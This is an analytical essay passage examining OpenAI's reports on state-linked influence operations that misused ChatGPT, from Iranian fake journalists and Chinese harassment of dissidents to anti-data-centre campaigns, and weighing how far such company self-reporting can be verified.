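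The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", depended more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names at roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers.

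The outlets differed in how much they checked what they published. NPR reports that one invented author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can publish without review. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NBC News. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the operators' batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies, Category 2.

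Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. If he is right, better text can also improve distribution. Editors decide whether to publish an article partly on its prose, and a published article reaches the outlet's readers, whereas better prose makes little difference to a fake account with no followers.

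OpenAI says that across the 30 influence operations it has exposed, those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is very plausible, but the ratings can't prove it, because an operation enters Category 4 by getting into the mainstream media. Readership figures for particular articles would be better evidence, and an outlet's Facebook follower count is a poor substitute for them.

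### Experiments on persuasion

Even good readership figures would not show whether anyone changed their mind. Experiments can test this directly, because researchers randomly choose who sees what and then measure opinions.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes an experiment run about two months before the 2024 election, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for either Harris or Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris version moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies measured for campaign advertisements in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters less. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points.

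These are large effects for political persuasion, and they suggest that OpenAI was right in 2024 to keep its models out of campaigning until it knew more. But the participants had agreed to talk with an AI, and the researchers measured what they said about the candidates rather than how they voted. A propagandist would first have to get a stranger to talk at length, which is again a problem of distribution. That problem can be solved, as the Cambodian romance scammers showed by using targeted advertisements.

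*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025), a *PNAS Nexus* paper co-authored by Linvill, studied DCWeekly, a propaganda website with ties to Russia. In 2023 the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, and it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. When the researchers showed people articles from before and after the change, the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study could not show that more people read the site's articles after the change.

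### China's "cyber special operations"

Some operations don't need an audience. The clearest example is China's "cyber special operations", the effort behind the campaign against Japan's prime minister that ChatGPT refused to help plan. In status reports that OpenAI described in February 2026, the user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, wrote that 300 people in one province were doing this work.

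In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister, after she criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and accusations that she had far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report describing a similarly structured campaign that was already under way.

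Investigators found one of its hashtags, which means "right-wing symbiont", on several platforms from late October. The audience was tiny, with 108 views for the most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, and fewer than ten for each YouTube video. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Better planning from ChatGPT would probably not have made the campaign succeed.

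The figures for the wider effort look equally poor. In one update, the user wrote that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3 per cent) had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

However, much of this work was meant to silence particular people, and it can do that even if only the victim sees it. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such material was spreading. Operators also said they had provoked a critic named Hui Bo into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and created dozens of accounts that imitated his. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account and that a search for his name brought up impostors. In another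 report, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law.

OpenAI's May 2024 report on five operations named revealscum.com, a website run by Spamouflage, and rated Spamouflage no higher than Category 2. In this campaign, the user's 2025 prompts described publishing the personal information of more than 20 dissidents on what appears to be the same site, to put psychological pressure on them. The low rating was probably correct as a measure of spread, but it didn't measure the harm the site could do to the people named on it.

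According to the user's reports, some dissidents had lost followers, become less active or given up entirely. Three of the accounts the operators targeted, including Hui's, were still active on 30 November 2025. OpenAI did not name anyone who had reportedly given up, so outsiders cannot check whether the harassment was the cause.

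## Whether a company can be trusted to report on misuse of its own product

Only OpenAI can see what the people it bans typed into ChatGPT, so many of these cases would probably never have become public without its reports. In February 2025 the company connected a set of tweets with long articles that a Chinese operation had translated into Spanish and published in Latin America. Nimmo told reporters that his team could not have made the connection "without our view of their use of AI", according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

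OpenAI also does some things that a company trying to exaggerate would probably avoid. It admits when it cannot identify who is behind an operation, and it has put many of the operations it has found in the two lowest categories of the Breakout Scale. It usually publishes enough about websites, hashtags and bylines for outsiders to check part of its work.

### The International Burke Institute

The case OpenAI published in August 2026 shows how far such checking can go. The company had banned a cluster of accounts, very likely in Russia, whose users mainly wrote social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute. The institute called itself an "expert community", gave a street address in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

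OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some had the wrong author. Three researchers had written an article on migration for the Migration Policy Institute, but the Burke website credited it to Kate Howell, supposedly one of Burke's experts. The photograph next to her name showed an Australian professor of food chemistry.

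Alongside the copied research, the site published its own "sovereignty index", which presented Russia favourably, and polemical reports on Western countries. In one report, the writers compared France under Emmanuel Macron to a safe that someone had opened and was selling off in parts. ChatGPT wrote neither the articles nor the reports. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but most of its other posts got few views, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3.

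In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt could check the list of experts directly because she works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. At least three of its current and former experts were on the list, and none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied the website's claim that it was a partner. Meta also acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and reported that the operators had tried to place invented papers by invented authors on real academic websites.

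The Jerusalem Post quotes a statement in which the institute "strongly rejects" the account in the French newspaper *Le Monde*, which had covered OpenAI's findings. Brandt points out that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial.

All this is strong evidence that the institute was not what it claimed to be, but much weaker evidence that people in Russia were promoting it, since outsiders can't see the Russian-language prompts. Meta's findings help, but Meta started from information that OpenAI had shared. A handful of real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI said it could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia.

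### Verification, selection and privacy

Social media companies used to let outsiders check more than OpenAI does. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024. In October 2022, for instance, Twitter gave researchers the posts from six networks that had targeted the US midterms. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 per cent) had no likes. DiResta writes that the researchers' own evidence did not always support a platform's description of a network. OpenAI's readers mostly get descriptions, screenshots and selected examples, so they are less likely to discover a mistake.

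OpenAI can reasonably reply that Twitter was releasing public posts, whereas the key evidence in its own cases is private conversations. Publishing those conversations would also show threat actors how investigators caught them. But neither reason explains why OpenAI couldn't release a full list of the public posts it matched to an operation.

AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific review, notes that individual cases of AI-enabled crime are well established but systematic data on how common it is is limited. OpenAI's reports can't fill that gap, because they cover only the people the company caught and then chose to write about.

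Researchers still have few sources on misuse besides companies' own reports. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) uses reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to conclude that threat actors rarely use language models for novel attacks. That conclusion could be wrong even if every reported case is accurate, if the most skilled attackers avoid detection or run open-weight models.

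Some critics think OpenAI deliberately plays down the danger of its models. *CAI* (2025), a paper presenting a rival AI tool for cybersecurity, calls the company "particularly adept at minimizing the offensive potential of its models". That charge is harder to defend now that OpenAI has rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity.

The investigations also reduce users' privacy. Few readers will object that OpenAI read the status reports that exposed China's "cyber special operations", but a dissident or journalist who pastes a draft into ChatGPT is presumably exposed to the same kind of investigation.

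OpenAI says it tries to stop threats without disrupting everyday users' work. Looking for patterns across many requests should reduce wrongful bans, but investigators still have to examine conversations that turn out to be harmless. Because the case studies cover banned accounts, readers can't tell how many other users' conversations the investigators read.

### Commercial and political interests

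In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses on technology, calls AI companies' threat reports marketing. Businesses hesitate to adopt AI they don't trust, and a report that describes how a company detected and stopped an attacker reassures them. Forrester still thinks security teams that dismiss the reports as marketing will miss useful information. That seems right, but the desire to reassure customers also gives OpenAI a reason to publish its successes and keep quiet about abuse it noticed too late.

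Several reports also promote OpenAI's politics. The June 2026 edition opens with the company's mission to build "democratic AI" under "common-sense rules". SiliconANGLE (2025) noticed the same "democratic AI" message in the October 2025 edition. That edition links to OpenAI's statement of its approach to national security. Exposing Chinese abuses helps a company that wants Washington to see American AI as a democratic alternative to China's. But OpenAI has also exposed operations that fit this message less well, such as the one run by the Israeli company STOIC.

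The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded AI companies, lists the regular misuse reports among OpenAI's achievements. It also recommends that OpenAI align its policy positions with its stated safety commitments. One of the experts' complaints was that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, a California AI safety bill.

### The June 2026 report on data centres

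OpenAI had the most direct stake in its report of 10 June 2026, about Chinese attempts to turn Americans against data centres. The company needs data centres to run its models, and Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* mentions a $500 billion one in Ohio that OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia are backing.

OpenAI described two clusters of accounts. Users in the first, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They based some of these on a real regional newspaper's coverage of capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power suppliers in advance to be available. Likely inauthentic accounts on X posted the results beside links to genuine news stories. The same users asked for insults aimed at Li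 Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him.

The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. The users asked for the cartoons to show Donald Trump and leave out China and Xi Jinping. They also requested comments with antisemitic themes, and material in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan.

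Users in both clusters wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. Those in the first cluster also had ChatGPT edit work reports about running believable Facebook accounts and avoiding detection. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, but it did not name the company or show what tied it to those clients. In the second cluster, one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters, and many prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system. OpenAI could not establish where these users worked. The evidence that both groups were Chinese is fairly convincing, but readers cannot see most of the evidence about their employers.

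OpenAI rated the activity Category 1, and most of the posts drew little or no response. The rating comes at the end of the "Tech and Tariffs" part, so it isn't entirely clear that it covers both campaigns. But OpenAI also found no meaningful spread of the data centre posts beyond the operation's own activity.

The weakest part of the report concerns OpenAI's own reputation, where the company was both the investigator and the alleged victim. From late 2025, a group of X accounts posted that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, a claim OpenAI calls "entirely false". None of them appeared to have used text from ChatGPT. OpenAI linked them to "Tech and Tariffs" because they repeatedly amplified its accounts, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. A bot network for hire could produce the same overlap while working for different customers. OpenAI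 also compared itself with rare earths companies that Chinese accounts had attacked in 2022, and wrote that the operation "should raise concerns".

#### How others used it

Politicians and investors were already blaming China for opposition to data centres. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) recounts that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum complained in May of "foreign-sourced dark money". On 4 June, House Republicans asked for an investigation. The next day, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported similar accusations from the AI industry.

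TNW's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing of OpenAI's report "convenient". The known posts date from January, five months before publication. OpenAI also took about four months to report the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, so the delay is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI's decision to devote a whole edition to two failed campaigns is more questionable.

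But Nimmo did not support the idea that China had caused the opposition. "The debate existed already," he told reporters, adding that OpenAI had seen no signs that the operation had succeeded in interfering with it. His statements are hard to reconcile with a simple attempt to discredit the protesters.

Not everyone in Washington was as cautious as he was. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department on the day of publication to investigate Chinese influence, according to News Times' *China-linked influence operations tap US divisions on AI* (2026). Five days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, published *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026). It recommended sanctions on Chinese influence contractors and the officials who hire them, and suggested considering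 tighter export controls. It also called for the government to give "victim companies" legal and diplomatic support, and intelligence to help them sue.

OpenAI had written that the operation was significant "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion", but because it showed Chinese operators testing narratives against AI infrastructure. The think tank quoted the words about testing narratives but left out the first half of the sentence and the fact that the campaign had reached almost nobody. OpenAI is not responsible for these omissions, although its emphasis on the threat made them easy.

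Researchers outside the industry were more restrained. Clemson's Darren Linvill told NPR that "we haven't found much" evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort on data centres. Kyle Chan, a China expert at Brookings, said in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) that the campaign fitted a broader pattern of Chinese actors amplifying legitimate American grievances. He wanted more evidence before estimating the campaign's impact but thought it was worth tracking.

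Graham Webster of Stanford criticised a separate report by a cryptocurrency advocacy group for treating Chinese state media's coverage of the issue as a sign of a campaign. He said it was normal for such outlets to pick up stories from the American press. Dina Sadek of Graphika told WIRED that domestic actors were leading the online opposition.

#### Electricity prices and a later check

OpenAI described the operators as "claiming" that data centres raised household bills, but did not examine whether this was true. The auctions the operators wrote about were real. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* notes that the 2027/2028 auction run by PJM, a large American grid operator, reached its price cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day and still fell short of its reliability target. This shows that the operators were exploiting a real problem, which Americans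 had reason to worry about without China's influence, though it doesn't show how much of the price data centres caused or how much any household will pay. By early August, 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, according to a University of Pennsylvania survey cited in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

Later that month, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. X's screenshots included an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", that OpenAI had also listed in June. Linvill searched for it in a Clemson archive of suspended X accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 of the accounts, none with any engagement. He told Business Insider that these were "very, very clearly connected" to OpenAI's case.

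Linvill confirmed that the posts existed and that hardly anyone had seen them, but he could not confirm from X data that the operators worked for a contractor with provincial clients. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has companies that depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh said every report he had seen on this propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest".

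By contrast, 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti Data Center Slop With AI* found Facebook pages whose AI-generated images opposing data centres had received thousands of likes. These pages had a much larger audience than the Chinese campaign, but OpenAI's report did not mention them.

### Proposals for outside checks

The simplest remedy would be to revive the arrangement DiResta describes and give researchers the public posts, account names and web addresses in each case. They could then measure reach and look for coordination themselves without reading anyone's chats, though they couldn't test an attribution based on prompts.

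*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. If such audits included threat investigations, auditors could check a company's misuse reports against the private evidence, in confidence, and compare the published cases with the unpublished ones. This would address whether the reports are accurate and whether the published cases are a fair selection, but it would also let more people read users' conversations. The auditors would need to be genuinely independent, which is uncommon so far. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some outside testers are paid by the developers they test.

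European law may force OpenAI to accept some outside scrutiny. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had classified an AI chatbot this way, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has four months to comply. Search Engine Journal says the new duties include undergoing an independent audit at least once a year, sharing data with regulators and giving approved researchers access for certain studies of systemic risk.

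These rules concern the risks of the service as a whole, and it is unclear whether auditors or researchers could see the records behind a particular threat report. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be settled only as the Commission supervises the company.

Brandt wants AI companies to make threat reporting routine, as social media companies did, so that researchers and other firms have a consistent public record. A common format would make the cases easier to compare. Some of OpenAI's reports, including the June 2025 edition, contain tables that sort attackers' activities into standard categories. A shared register already exists, and OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026) is its entry for the Burke Institute case. But the entry is an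 AI-generated summary based on a news article, so it adds no evidence of its own. To estimate how common misuse is from such a register, researchers would also need companies to disclose how many accounts they investigated, how many they banned and how many cases they left unpublished.
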